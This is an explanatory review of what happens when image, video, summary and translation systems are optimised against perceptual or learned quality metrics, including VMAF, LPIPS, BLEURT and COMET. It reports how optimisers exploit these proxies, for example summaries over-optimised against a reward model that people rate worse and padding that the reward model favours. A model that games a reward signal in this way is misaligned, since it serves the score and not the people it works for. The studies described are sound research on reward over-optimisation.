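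The GTI-CNN metric was designed to tolerate small geometric changes. Its network has four stages that filter the image, discard some of the resulting values and set negative values to zero. This makes the metric less sensitive to shifts but also loses information that affects how an image looks.

Squared pixel error passes the recovery test trivially, because its only minimum is the original photograph. It fails by producing blur when the input leaves the answer uncertain. A many-to-one metric can fail even when the exact answer is available, because other images score just as well.

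### What happened when networks trained on the metrics

Ding and colleagues dropped the metrics that did worst in the recovery test and those with similar designs, which left the 11 whose networks the 25 viewers compared. With one network per metric for each of four tasks, there were 44 networks in total. The tasks were:

- removing heavy random noise
- removing motion blur
- enlarging an image fourfold
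- compressing an image to about a quarter of a bit per pixel.

Every network was trained first on mean absolute error (MAE), the absolute form of pixel error, and then on its assigned metric. To check that the training had worked, the researchers tested whether each network scored better on its own metric than the ten networks trained on other metrics. Of the 44 networks, 43 did, and the other came second to a network trained on a metric that produced very similar images. Failed training alone therefore does not explain the poor images.

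LPIPS and DISTS produced the best images for deblurring, super-resolution and compression. They performed similarly except in super-resolution, where DISTS was significantly better. MS-SSIM and MAE were best for noise removal. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to what each task requires. Noise removal requires separating an image from unwanted variation, so a tendency towards smoothness helps. The other three tasks require the network to supply detail that the input has lost, so a metric that represents texture has the advantage.

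MS-SSIM did not beat MAE by a statistically significant margin on any task, although it matches human ratings in standard image collections far better. Many of the other metrics also match those ratings well, but networks trained on them produced worse images than those trained on MAE. Because every network had started with MAE training, this suggests that switching to those metrics produced worse images than keeping MAE.

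The metrics also left characteristic faults:

| Training metric | What it compares | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | Pixels | Blur, lost texture |
| MS-SSIM | Brightness, contrast and structure at several scales | Blur, some colour errors |
| NLPD | Local brightness and contrast, modelled on early vision | Blur, a red tint after compression |
| CW-SSIM | Wavelet patterns, with tolerance for small shifts | Strong blur, repeating patterns |
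| FSIM and VSI | Edge strength combined with other features | Ringing (ripples beside edges) |
| GMSD | Edge strength only | Ringing, images that are too dark |
| MAD | Statistics of filter responses | White dots |
| VIF | Information retained from the original | Exaggerated contrast, washed-out colours |
| LPIPS and DISTS | Network activations | Noise left in smooth areas |

Blur was most common with pixel error and with metrics that compare pixels fairly directly. Most of the other faults correspond to information that a metric omits. FSIM, VSI and GMSD depend heavily on the strength of local edges, so ripples with similar edge strength can score well. GMSD does not measure overall brightness, which probably explains the dark images. It also scores an image by how much the edge error varies from place to place, so an image with a large but uniform edge error gets a perfect score.

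LPIPS and DISTS also had faults. In noise removal, networks trained on them sometimes left noise in smooth areas because it resembled plausible texture. In super-resolution, networks trained on DISTS could produce convincing fine detail that differed from the original, which would matter in a medical scan, though it may be harmless in a holiday photograph.

### Agreement on ordinary images and on optimised ones

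The same experiment can be used to compare how well each metric agrees with people on ordinary images and on images produced by optimisation. For ordinary images, Ding and colleagues used TID2013, a set of 3,000 human-rated images with standard distortions such as noise, blur and compression. For optimised images, they calculated how often each metric agreed with viewers' choices between the team's deblurred images, where guessing would score 0.5.

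| Metric | Rank correlation on TID2013 | Agreement on deblurred images |
|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.889 | 0.470 |
| FSIM | 0.851 | 0.490 |
| DISTS | 0.830 | 0.790 |
| GMSD | 0.823 | 0.454 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.816 | 0.568 |
| LPIPS | 0.670 | 0.788 |

VSI had the highest correlation on the ordinary images but did slightly worse than guessing on the deblurred ones. LPIPS had the lowest correlation of these six on the ordinary images but almost tied for first on the deblurred ones. A developer who chose a training metric by its TID2013 score would have picked VSI, whose deblurred images had severe ringing.

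The second column is not a pure test of robustness to optimisation, because the deblurred images include those optimised for the metric being tested as well as those optimised for the other ten. The four researchers had designed DISTS, but LPIPS, which came from a different group, did almost as well, so the gap between the two columns does not depend on DISTS.

Poor results with perceptual metrics may instead arise because the optimiser gets stuck in a local minimum, a poor solution that no small change improves. Complex metrics can have many of these. Better optimisation would then help, whereas it would make the results worse if the metric gave high scores to bad images. *HoOPOE* (2026) examines this question for computer-generated holograms, where the aim is to suppress a grainy pattern called speckle. It concludes that local minima are not the main reason existing metrics perform poorly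 as training targets there. For CVVDP, a detailed model of human vision, it traces the problem to images whose quality the metric systematically misjudges. Ding and colleagues found evidence of both problems in their recovery test, so the main cause may vary between metrics.

### A successful replacement in image compression

Careful use of a perceptual metric can still produce a gain that people notice. In *ProxIQA*, Chen, Bampis and colleagues (2019) trained a compression network on VMAF, a Netflix quality metric that combines several measurements in a model fitted to human ratings. VMAF is not suitable for using directly in this kind of training, so they trained a small network to imitate it. When they kept the imitation fixed, the compression network learned to produce images that exploited its errors. In one case the imitation predicted a score of 97.74 out of 100 when the real VMAF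 score was 5.35. They avoided this by continually retraining the imitation on the compression network's latest outputs.

In the final test, 41 volunteers compared images from this network with images from one trained on squared pixel error, using ten photographs at four levels of compression. For the same rated quality, the VMAF-trained network needed 17.7% fewer bits on average, with savings between 9% and 32.3% depending on the photograph. Measured by VMAF, the average saving was 23% on the full set of 24 photographs from which the ten came. The volunteers' ratings therefore supported most of the gain VMAF predicted, though the two figures cover different sets of images. Pixel error also remained part of the training score to keep training stable, so VMAF was added to the old proxy and did not completely replace it.

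### Does a more accurate metric make a better training target?

The 11 metrics that Ding and colleagues compared differ in many ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of accuracy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a more consistent design in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*. They built six metrics with the same formula as DISTS but varied the network that supplies the features. Five used networks pretrained on large image collections. The sixth used a random VGG-16 network and random weights in the formula.

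The researchers first measured how well each metric agreed with human ratings on four image collections. They then trained SwinIR, a super-resolution network, on absolute pixel error for 100,000 steps and continued for 400,000 steps on each perceptual metric. Four automatic quality models scored the enlarged images without comparing them to the originals. The researchers put these scores on a common scale from 1 to 100 and averaged them.

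| Source of features | Rank correlation with human ratings | Image quality, perceptual metric only | Image quality with an adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.853 | 59.4 | 61.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 54.4 | 62.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.774 | 56.5 | 61.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.750 | 57.9 | 61.9 |
| CLIP-ViT | 0.701 | 42.0 | 62.0 |
| VGG-16, random weights | 0.638 | 58.0 | 55.7 |

Training on pixel error alone produced images that scored 52.0, compared with 64.4 for the original photographs. Five of the six perceptual metrics beat pixel error when used on their own, but CLIP-ViT, a network trained to match images with captions, did much worse. A network with random weights was the least accurate metric but the second-best training target.

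Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that metrics that judge images accurately are not reliably effective as training targets. The rank correlation between the first two columns of numbers is only 0.2, which is negligible with six metrics, but the random network is responsible for much of the low figure. Without it, the correlation is 0.6, and VGG-16 comes first in both columns. Five metrics are too few to establish a relationship, but the results are compatible with accuracy being a useful but unreliable guide among metrics built on trained networks.

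Random features may work as a training target because training mainly requires a score that gets worse as the output moves away from the reference and that doesn't reward ugly intermediate results. Random filters preserve a good deal of information about an image and may be adequate for that. Ranking damaged images as people would is a different task, because the metric must weigh noise against blur or a colour shift. The experiment did not test this explanation.

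The results also don't fully fit the explanation based on many-to-one mappings. All six metrics follow the DISTS design, which is meant to keep different images distinct, yet training on them still produced checkerboard patterns or, with transformer networks, long streaks in fine texture. Reserving the perfect score for the original image prevents a wrong image from getting that score, but doesn't determine which imperfect image scores best when the original can't be recovered. LPIPS lacks this safeguard, yet it was among the best training targets in the earlier comparison.

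### The effect of an adversarial loss

The last column of the table gives the results when training also used an adversarial loss, which rewards images that a second network, retrained alongside the first, classifies as real photographs. Quality rose for all five metrics with trained features, and they ended up within half a point of one another. CLIP-ViT improved by 20 points, from last place to second. Quality fell only for the metric with random features, by 2.3 points.

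Adding pixel error back into the training score had a smaller effect. It raised CLIP-ViT from 42.0 to 52.9, but the other five changed by less than three points, and some fell.

Blau and Michaeli's theory could explain the larger gain. The second network estimates how far the outputs are from the distribution of natural photographs, which distance from a reference image does not measure. In their experiment with noisy digits, they combined squared error with an adversarial loss, and as they increased the weight of the adversarial loss, the restored digits changed from blurred and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. On this view, much of the improvement that developers attribute to a better perceptual metric may come from the adversarial loss they add at the same time.

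Four models, not people, scored the images in this study, and their scores sometimes conflicted sharply. MANIQA scored the images produced by training on CLIP-ViT alone at 28 and those produced by training on VGG-16 at 54, while LIQE scored the CLIP-ViT images slightly higher. With the adversarial loss, LIQE also scored some enlarged images marginally higher than the original photographs. The half-point differences in the last column are therefore too small to identify a best metric. The study also covered only one network and one task.

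### Final results without a curve

Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected judgements of image quality only for fully trained networks, as did Ding and colleagues. The recovery test comes closest to showing a decline, since some images ended up looking worse than the JPEG they started from, but its results cover only the starting and final images.

The experiments therefore show that many metrics are poorly matched to image quality, but they do not show when image quality peaked during training. For example, CLIP-ViT training ended ten points below pixel-error training. The images may have got worse from the first step, in which case the metric was unsuitable from the start. They may equally have improved for the first 50,000 steps and then got worse, in which case stopping early would have produced better images than pixel error did.

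## Can a perceptual score rise while images get worse?

A perceptual score can rise while images get worse, and the clearest cases involve programs with more freedom than a restoration network. A deblurring network, for example, has to recover a particular sharp photograph from a blurred one. A program that prepares images for compression can alter them, and an image generator starts from only a written description.

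Compression also offers a simple baseline, which is to compress the picture without altering it first. If viewers prefer that version, optimising the score has made the picture look worse.

### Altering pictures before compression

In 2022, Siniukov and colleagues used this baseline to test small networks they had trained to raise a picture's score after JPEG compression. Each network had about 33,000 weights, and the target metric compared the compressed result with the original picture. Training needs gradients, which ordinary JPEG blocks, so the researchers trained with an imitation of JPEG that gradients can pass through and tested on real JPEG.

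The targeted metrics were LPIPS, DISTS, VIF and HaarPSI, which compares wavelet patterns. The networks were trained on 11,000 pictures and tested on 1,500 new ones. Under very heavy simulated compression, the score improved for 100% of the new pictures with VIF, 97.8% with LPIPS, 93.6% with DISTS and 83% with HaarPSI. The largest improvements were 98.0% for VIF, 36.8% for LPIPS, 34.5% for DISTS and 22.6% for HaarPSI.

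The researchers then showed 531 people pairs of compressed pictures, one altered beforehand and one not, and asked which was better.

| Target metric | Average gain with real JPEG | Average gain on the pictures people rated | Altered version scored higher | People chose the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIF | 20.4% | 12.5% | 76.3% | 1.3% |
| LPIPS | 18.9% | 12.7% | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| DISTS | 6.3% | 5.2% | 73.8% | 22.4% |
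| HaarPSI | 2.0% | −1.0% | 57.5% | 17.9% |

People preferred the untouched version for all four metrics. The result is weakest for HaarPSI, because its average score fell slightly on the rated pictures. The test also used only a few pictures, so the exact percentages may depend on which ones the researchers picked.

A smaller gain in the score did not mean less visible damage. DISTS scores rose much less than LPIPS scores, and the researchers describe DISTS as the more resistant metric, but people chose the pictures altered for DISTS less often than those altered for LPIPS.

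Both metrics rose most on low-contrast photographs and did not rise on high-contrast ones. This suggests that the networks raised the scores partly by adding contrast, which was already known to raise VMAF, Netflix's video metric.

### How contrast raised VMAF

VMAF compares each frame of a processed video with the original. In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019), Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues tried two common filters before compression. One sharpened edges, and the other, histogram equalisation, spread the brightness values over a wider range. On a time-lapse clip of a bay, equalisation raised VMAF from 68 to 74, while SSIM fell from 0.88 to 0.86. The example frames looked almost the same before and after filtering, but the researchers did not test this with viewers.

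Zhi Li, an engineer at Netflix, traced the effect to two of the measurements that VMAF combines. As Li (2020), in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, explains, the first is VIF. In each small region, VIF treats the processed picture as the original multiplied by a gain g, plus some noise. For a single region, the score simplifies to

VIF = log(1 + g²S/(V + N)) / log(1 + S/N),

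where S is the variance of the original's detail, V is the noise that processing added, and N is a fixed amount of noise that represents human vision. An unprocessed copy has g = 1 and V = 0, so it scores exactly 1. Compression weakens detail and adds noise, which lowers the score. Multiplying the whole picture by 1.5, however, gives g = 1.5 and V = 0. If S is three times N, VIF is then log 7.75 / log 4, or about 1.48, well above the score of a perfect copy.

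The second component, the detail loss metric (DLM), normally gives no credit for detail stronger than the original's. But if the balance between horizontal and vertical detail stays almost unchanged, DLM treats the extra detail as a deliberate increase in contrast and raises the score.

Li notes that sharpening and contrast adjustment can improve a picture for viewers if applied properly, but VMAF tends to overestimate quality when they are overdone. To measure this overestimation, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021), in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, searched for filter settings that raised VMAF on 618 videos. The most effective filter, which adjusted contrast separately in each area of the frame, raised the score by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%.

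In a viewing test, 114 people compared versions of six videos. They preferred the untouched version in 58.3% of the comparisons that included it, so many of the changes did little visible harm. But viewers rated two treatments with similar average VMAF gains very differently. A tone-mapping filter, which redistributes brightness, gained 37.0 and received the best ratings, ahead of the original, while sharpening combined with a brightness correction gained 34.6 and received the worst.

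### The "no enhancement gain" version

In 2020 Netflix released a second version, VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"). It caps the gain g at 1 in VIF and prevents detail stronger than the original's from raising the DLM score, so neither component can exceed 1.

Li compared the two versions on one frame of a standard test clip. The comparison included Google's software for the AV1 video format, which has a setting that processes video to raise its VMAF score. Scores normally stop at 100, but Li removed that limit to show the full effect.

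| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalised | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed with AV1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with AV1, tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The cap reversed the ranking of the two compressed frames, but it did not change the metric's correlation with viewers' ratings on two collections of compressed video. Tests on these ordinary outputs could not have shown which version of the metric was safer to optimise, even though the two differed greatly in their robustness to contrast and sharpening.

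The cap also changes what VMAF measures. NEG lowers the score for contrast whether viewers like it or not. Netflix recommended NEG for comparing compression methods, where the aim is to stay faithful to the source, and kept the original VMAF for judging compression and enhancement together.

The repair only partly worked. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* reports that sharpening plus brightness correction still raised NEG by 5.9% on average and by up to 23.6%, with a gain above 5% on 15 of 22 videos. The best filter had raised the original VMAF by an average of 63%, so the cap removed most of the gain. Viewers had rated this combination worst, but they saw it only with settings tuned for the original VMAF, so their ratings cannot establish how much damage the NEG-tuned settings did. The project's web page includes an example in which NEG rose by 13.66% with no visible change.

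### Training a codec on the repaired metric

NEG soon became a target too, when AOMedia's *Add tune=vmaf_neg mode* added a setting to the AV1 software that tunes compression for it. However, a neural network gives an optimiser far more control than a filter, which has only a few adjustable settings.

Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, tested this with three neural codecs. A codec's encoder turns a picture into a compact file, and its decoder turns the file back into a picture. NEG seemed a promising target because, of the metrics compared in an earlier study, it correlated best with viewers' ratings of pictures compressed with JPEG AI, a neural standard. The researchers started with codecs trained on squared pixel error, then retrained either the encoder or the decoder on NEG while keeping the other fixed. They measured pixel error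 as PSNR, in decibels, where higher values mean less error.

| Codec | Part retrained | NEG before and after | PSNR before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020 | Encoder | 79.8 → 82.8 | 31.6 → 29.2 |
| Cheng2020 | Decoder | 79.8 → 85.1 | 31.6 → 13.9 |
| Mbt2018 | Encoder | 78.8 → 82.5 | 31.7 → 29.9 |
| Mbt2018 | Decoder | 78.8 → 82.0 | 31.7 → 20.9 |
| TCM | Encoder | 87.2 → 89.4 | 35.2 → 31.9 |
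| TCM | Decoder | 87.2 → 89.9 | 35.2 → 13.6 |

NEG rose in all six cases. For the Cheng2020 decoder, the fall in PSNR corresponds to a roughly sixtyfold increase in squared pixel error. A lower PSNR does not by itself prove that a picture looks worse, since a sharper picture can have a larger pixel error. But the example pictures from this decoder have horizontal lines and ripples beside edges, and those from the other two decoders have checkerboard patterns. No panel of viewers rated the pictures.

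The encoders probably did less damage because their changes still had to pass through a decoder trained to produce ordinary pictures, whereas a retrained decoder sets the pixels itself. In another experiment that supports this explanation, the team retrained one block of the Cheng2020 decoder at a time, for a single pass through the training data. Retraining the first block lowered PSNR by 0.6 decibels, while retraining the last block, which is next to the output, lowered it by 8.1 decibels even though it has about a thirtieth as many parameters.

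Putting some of the old proxy back into the training score prevented the collapse. When NEG made up 80% of the quality part of the score, with 10% each for squared pixel error and MS-SSIM, the Cheng2020 decoder reached a NEG score of 81.8 with a PSNR of 31.1. Training on NEG alone raised the NEG score more than twice as much, but with the visible faults.

Netflix has since revised the metric again. The new version, announced in *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026), also measures unwanted additions to a picture, because DLM may be less sensitive to distracting faults such as blockiness. According to thenote.app's summary of the announcement, the NEG cap is now on by default. Fingscheidt and colleagues' experiments predate this version, so they do not show whether it would resist a retrained decoder.

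### What a reference image rules out

All of these metrics had the original picture for comparison, which makes them full-reference metrics. A no-reference metric scores a picture without an original.

A reference can limit exploitation by setting a ceiling on the score. If nothing scores higher than the original, an optimiser that reaches the original can't gain by moving away from it. The first version of VMAF lacked this ceiling, since an equalised frame could score 144 when the original scored 97. The NEG cap was meant to provide one.

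But a ceiling gives little protection when the optimiser can't get near it. A small compressed file can't hold everything in the original, so all the pictures a codec can produce from it are imperfect, and the metric may rank them wrongly. The damaged Cheng2020 pictures scored 85 on NEG, far below a perfect copy but above the ordinary compressed pictures, which scored 80. Several different pictures may also share the top score, as in Ding and colleagues' recovery test.

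Pixel error offers much stronger protection because it penalises every departure from the original, which is why a small amount of it stabilised the decoders. But it also penalises improvements, such as the tone-mapped videos that viewers rated above the originals. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* still recommends tracking similarity to the original alongside viewers' ratings, because people tend to choose the most attractive picture.

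The input also restricts the optimiser. A blurred photograph of a roof rules out most possible pictures, whereas a request for "a dog on a beach" fits many pictures and has no single correct one to compare them with. For such a request, the score has to work for any picture the generator can produce.

### Image generators and learned preference scores

Developers often adjust image generators after initial training to raise the score a reward model gives to an image and its text prompt. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo and four reward models. They passed reward-model gradients directly back into the generator instead of using reinforcement learning, which needs only the scores.

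The paper tracks the scores during a run that trained the generator only on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches its text. Two other reward models, HPS and HP, predict which pictures people prefer. ICT, like CLIP, measures how well a picture reflects its text.

| Training step | CLIP (target) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
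| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

For the first 200 steps, the CLIP score rose while the two preference scores barely fell. Between steps 300 and 400, CLIP rose by less than one percentage point while HP fell by more than three. Stopping at step 200 would have avoided nearly all of the decline in the preference scores. However, neither preference score ever rose above its starting value, so by those measures CLIP training never improved the images. ICT rose throughout, so an experiment that used it as the gold measure would have shown no decline.

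### Are weaker reward models easier to exploit?

Ba and colleagues assume, without proof, that weak reward models, which predict human preferences less accurately, are easier to exploit. They expect a weak model to overvalue superficial features that a generator can exaggerate, and a strong model to give more stable guidance. They class CLIP (60.3% accurate) and HPS (72.9%) as weak, and ICT (87.6%) and HP (88.5%) as strong. Both strong models, and one of the two datasets behind these accuracy figures, come from their own earlier work.

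The main evidence for the hypothesis is a run that began with all four reward models. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compared sample images with examples of known faults. If it detected signs of collapse, it removed the reward model it identified as the cause and returned training to an earlier point. It removed HPS at step 200, after finding excessive colour and vertical stripes, and CLIP at step 600, after finding blurred detail. Training then continued with ICT and HP to step 800 without further collapse. GPT-4o's assessments had matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples.

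This was a single run, though, and HPS failed before CLIP despite being more accurate. It is also uncertain whether HPS caused the collapse that experts dated to step 200. For one prompt in the same setting, the paper reports that the average HPS score fell from 0.256 to 0.224 between steps 100 and 500, while the ICT score rose from 0.784 to 0.866. If the generator had been exploiting HPS, the HPS score should have risen.

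Comparing versions of the method gives firmer support. When training used all four reward models throughout, 7.4% of pictures beat the original generator's on all four scores. This rose to 14.9% when GPT-4o could remove reward models and rewind training. Some of that gain may come from the rewinding, which would help whichever reward model was causing the problem.

Training on one reward model at a time produced results less favourable to the hypothesis. The researchers compared the best saved version of the generator from each run with the original on a standard set of prompts.

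| Reward model used in training | Accuracy | Pictures with a higher score on that model | Pictures with a higher HP score | Pictures worse on all four scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (weak) | 60.3% | 52.6% | 47.1% | 9.1% |
| HPS (weak) | 72.9% | 88.3% | 41.7% | 3.1% |
| ICT (strong) | 87.6% | 57.0% | 36.8% | 10.2% |
| HP (strong) | 88.5% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 4.1% |

The paper's joint collapse rate, the share of pictures that got worse on all four scores, was highest after training on ICT, a strong model, and lowest after training on HPS, a weak one. Training on ICT also lowered the HP score more often than training on either weak model did.

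However, the joint collapse rate is a poor test of exploitation. A picture counts as a joint collapse only if none of its scores rise, and exploiting a reward model raises that model's score. HPS training raised the HPS score for 88.3% of pictures, so the joint collapse rate for HPS training could not have exceeded 11.7%, however bad the pictures looked.

Human judgements are more informative, but the paper has no direct human comparison of weak-model and strong-model training. Ten annotators compared pictures from the researchers' final method with those from other generators. They preferred the final method to HPS training 74.2% of the time, to HP training 61.3% and to the original generator 76.3%. On a Bradley–Terry scale, these figures imply that people would prefer HP training to HPS training about 64% of the time, and HPS training to no extra training only about 53%. This favours the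 more accurate model, but it is an indirect estimate from one pair of reward models, which may differ in more than accuracy.

The strong models did not prevent collapse either, and Ba and colleagues collected examples from all four. Pictures over-optimised for HP had faulty edges and excessive colour. Those over-optimised for ICT had the mildest faults, looking smooth with little depth. In the paper's training curves, the share of pictures that improved on every score fell rapidly in all the single-model runs.

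Ba and colleagues offer a second explanation for such collapses that does not depend on accuracy. The best score a good picture can reach varies from prompt to prompt, but the usual training loss is a constant target C minus the reward, with the same C for every prompt. They argue that this pushes some pictures beyond the best score an acceptable picture can reach. But the push comes from the loss rewarding higher scores without limit, not from the constant, which disappears when the training program calculates gradients.

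Their method at first limits its target scores to those that the original generator's pictures have already reached. For each prompt, the generator makes 50 pictures, and the program keeps the Pareto frontier, the pictures that no other picture matches or beats on every score. Training then moves the scores of new pictures towards this frontier using optimal transport, a technique for moving one set of points onto another with the least total movement. Once GPT-4o has removed the unstable reward models, the program takes its targets from newly generated pictures instead, so the targets can rise during training.

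## Does a closer measure help for text, speech and checkable tasks?

Replacing word overlap with a learned score gave better summaries and translations. But in speech, training on a score designed to match human listeners produced recordings that people rated lower than the noisy originals.

The most direct comparison of an old proxy with a closer one comes from the work on summaries. People judged the summaries at increasing amounts of optimisation, so the results show which proxy led to an earlier peak in quality, whereas the image studies mostly judged finished networks.

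### Summaries chosen by word overlap or by a reward model

ROUGE, long the usual score for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared it with reward models on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the reward models on about 65,000 comparisons collected from paid labellers.

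A 1.3-billion-parameter language model wrote the candidate summaries. The researchers applied best-of-n with ROUGE and with each of three reward models, up to n = 2,048, or about 6.6 nats. Labellers then compared the chosen summaries with the ones written by the posts' authors.

Quality peaked at a smaller n with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. The peak was also substantially lower, and quality fell much faster after it. The order of the peaks is clear from the paper's plot, though the paper doesn't give their positions or heights. Even an earlier reward model, trained on about three-quarters as much data, outperformed ROUGE.

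The reward models' advantage over ROUGE on optimised summaries was larger than ROUGE's results on ordinary summaries would suggest. On summaries from models trained only to imitate human-written ones, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On summaries from a model trained against a reward model, ROUGE's agreement fell to about 50%, while the reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time. The trained models also scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the models they started from, although labellers preferred their summaries.

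The reward models did not prevent over-optimisation. In a separate test, the researchers used reinforcement learning against an earlier reward model and varied the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries more. As optimisation increased, their preference fell well short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two became anti-correlated. One policy in this test was about 250 nats from its starting point, far beyond the range of the best-of-n experiment.

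Replacing ROUGE with a reward model also changed the likely errors. ROUGE barely responds to sentence order, so a scrambled summary can score well. The reward models usually detected such faults. When the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

But the reward models were biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, whereas other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. When the "summary" was just the post's title, the larger model also scored it higher in about 42% of cases if the title was written twice instead of once. The smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did so in 15% of cases. The task's 48-token limit probably restricted how much a system could gain from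 such padding.

### Translation with BLEU and with neural metrics

Translation researchers have made a similar change. BLEU scores a translation by the sequences of up to four words it shares with a human translation, so a good synonym can lower the score as much as a wrong word. BLEURT and COMET are neural networks trained to predict the ratings people give to translations, and they match those ratings better than BLEU does.

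Researchers often optimise these metrics with minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. A translation model first writes many versions of a sentence. No correct translation is available, so the program treats each version in turn as if it were one. It scores every candidate h against all N versions, y₁ to y_N, and keeps the candidate with the highest average:

(1/N) Σⱼ u(h, yⱼ),

where u is the chosen metric. Like best-of-n, this method selects an output without changing the model, but it favours candidates that resemble the others. If nine versions say that a train leaves at noon and one says midnight, the odd one will usually lose, provided that the metric responds to the difference.

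In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021), professional translators marked the errors in translations chosen this way from 1,000 versions. A major error counted as 5 points and most minor errors as 1. The baseline was beam search, which looks for the translation with the highest probability under the model. The first two columns of scores are for English-to-German translation.

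| Selection method | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | Error points per sentence, English to German | Error points per sentence, German to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 | 0.345 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.855 | 0.323 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.139 | 0.380 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.445 | 0.307 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.571 | 0.302 |
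| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.661 | 0.272 |

BLEURT gave the fewest errors in both translation directions, although only its gains over beam search for translation into German were statistically significant. Replacing BLEU with BLEURT reduced the error score for translation into German by 10 to 15%. YiSi, which compares a language model's internal representations but is not trained on human ratings, did worst in that direction, so a neural metric is not automatically a better target than BLEU.

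The type of error changed too. BLEURT v0.2 produced 98 major errors involving terms that did not suit the context, compared with 151 for beam search, and 7 major omissions, compared with 18.

Meanwhile, the BLEU score fell from 34.3 to 25.4, so an experiment with BLEU as its gold measure would have recorded a severe decline where translators found an improvement. But BLEURT overstated that improvement. The chosen translations scored 79.0 on BLEURT, higher than the 75.6 for a professional human translation, even though the human translation had an error score of only 0.388. BLEURT had therefore diverged from the gold measure while it was still useful as a proxy.

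These ratings cover only selection from 1,000 versions, where BLEURT gave better translations than BLEU. They don't show how much selection would give the best translations with either metric.

### When selection by a neural metric made translations worse

The benefit of BLEURT depended on the candidate translations. With a translation model of 375 million parameters, MBR decoding with BLEURT raised the translators' average rating from 4.47 to 4.67 on a scale from 0 to 6. When Freitag and colleagues repeated the test with a model of 93 million parameters, the average rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55, although the BLEURT score rose slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5. They attribute the reversal to the poorer candidates produced by the smaller model.

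They also tried quality estimation metrics, which score a translation against the source sentence without comparing it to another translation. These metrics allow ordinary best-of-n selection, which needs 1,000 scores per sentence, while MBR decoding needs a million. The two they tried, COMET-QE-20 and COMET-QE-21, had been the best of their kind in the latest annual comparisons of translation metrics.

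Choosing translations with COMET-QE-20 or COMET-QE-21 gave worse results than beam search. Translators rated the output 4.05 with COMET-QE-20 and 3.44 with COMET-QE-21, compared with 4.47 for beam search. Some of the chosen sentences had nothing to do with the source. Even so, COMET-QE-21 scored its selections higher on average (12.8) than a human translation (11.4).

MBR decoding offers some protection against this fault, because a sentence unrelated to the source usually resembles few of the other versions. Those versions partly serve as a reference, like the reference picture used by an image metric. The method cannot help if most of the versions are poor, as the result with the smaller translation model suggests.

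### Wrong numbers and names

A closer metric can also reduce common errors while allowing more of a particular kind. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) uses MBR decoding to look for errors that COMET misses. In one example, a musician leaves a band in 1970 in the source but in 1980 in the translation chosen with COMET. In another, the translation changes the Algerian president's name from Tebboune to Tebboene.

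They checked the numbers in translations between German and English, then removed by hand the mismatches that were acceptable rewordings, such as "15:00" for "3 pm".

| Metric used for selection | Genuine number errors |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

The newer version was worse, even though it was trained on ratings based on the kind of detailed error marking that Freitag and colleagues' translators produced. An earlier test had not revealed the weakness. Researchers changed only the numbers in a correct human translation, and COMET usually preferred the correct version.

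Candidate translations rarely differ only in a number. One may have the right year but an awkward phrase, while another is fluent but has the wrong year. Which one scores higher depends on how heavily the metric penalises each error, and COMET penalised the wrong year too lightly. Testing a metric on isolated errors can show that it detects them, but not whether it penalises them enough.

Amrhein and Sennrich then retrained COMET with synthetic examples of such errors, which narrowed the gap with beam search but did not close it. For translation into English, a score of how well the numbers matched the source rose from 90.3 to 92.7, compared with 95.9 for beam search. The score for names rose from 65.3 to 66.5, compared with 71.6 for beam search.

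Different neural metrics may miss the same translation errors. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) compared automatic scores with human ratings and found that neural metrics overestimate the quality of translations chosen by MBR decoding, even when one metric is used for selection and another for evaluation. People gave higher ratings to translations chosen with several metrics together than to those chosen with a single metric.

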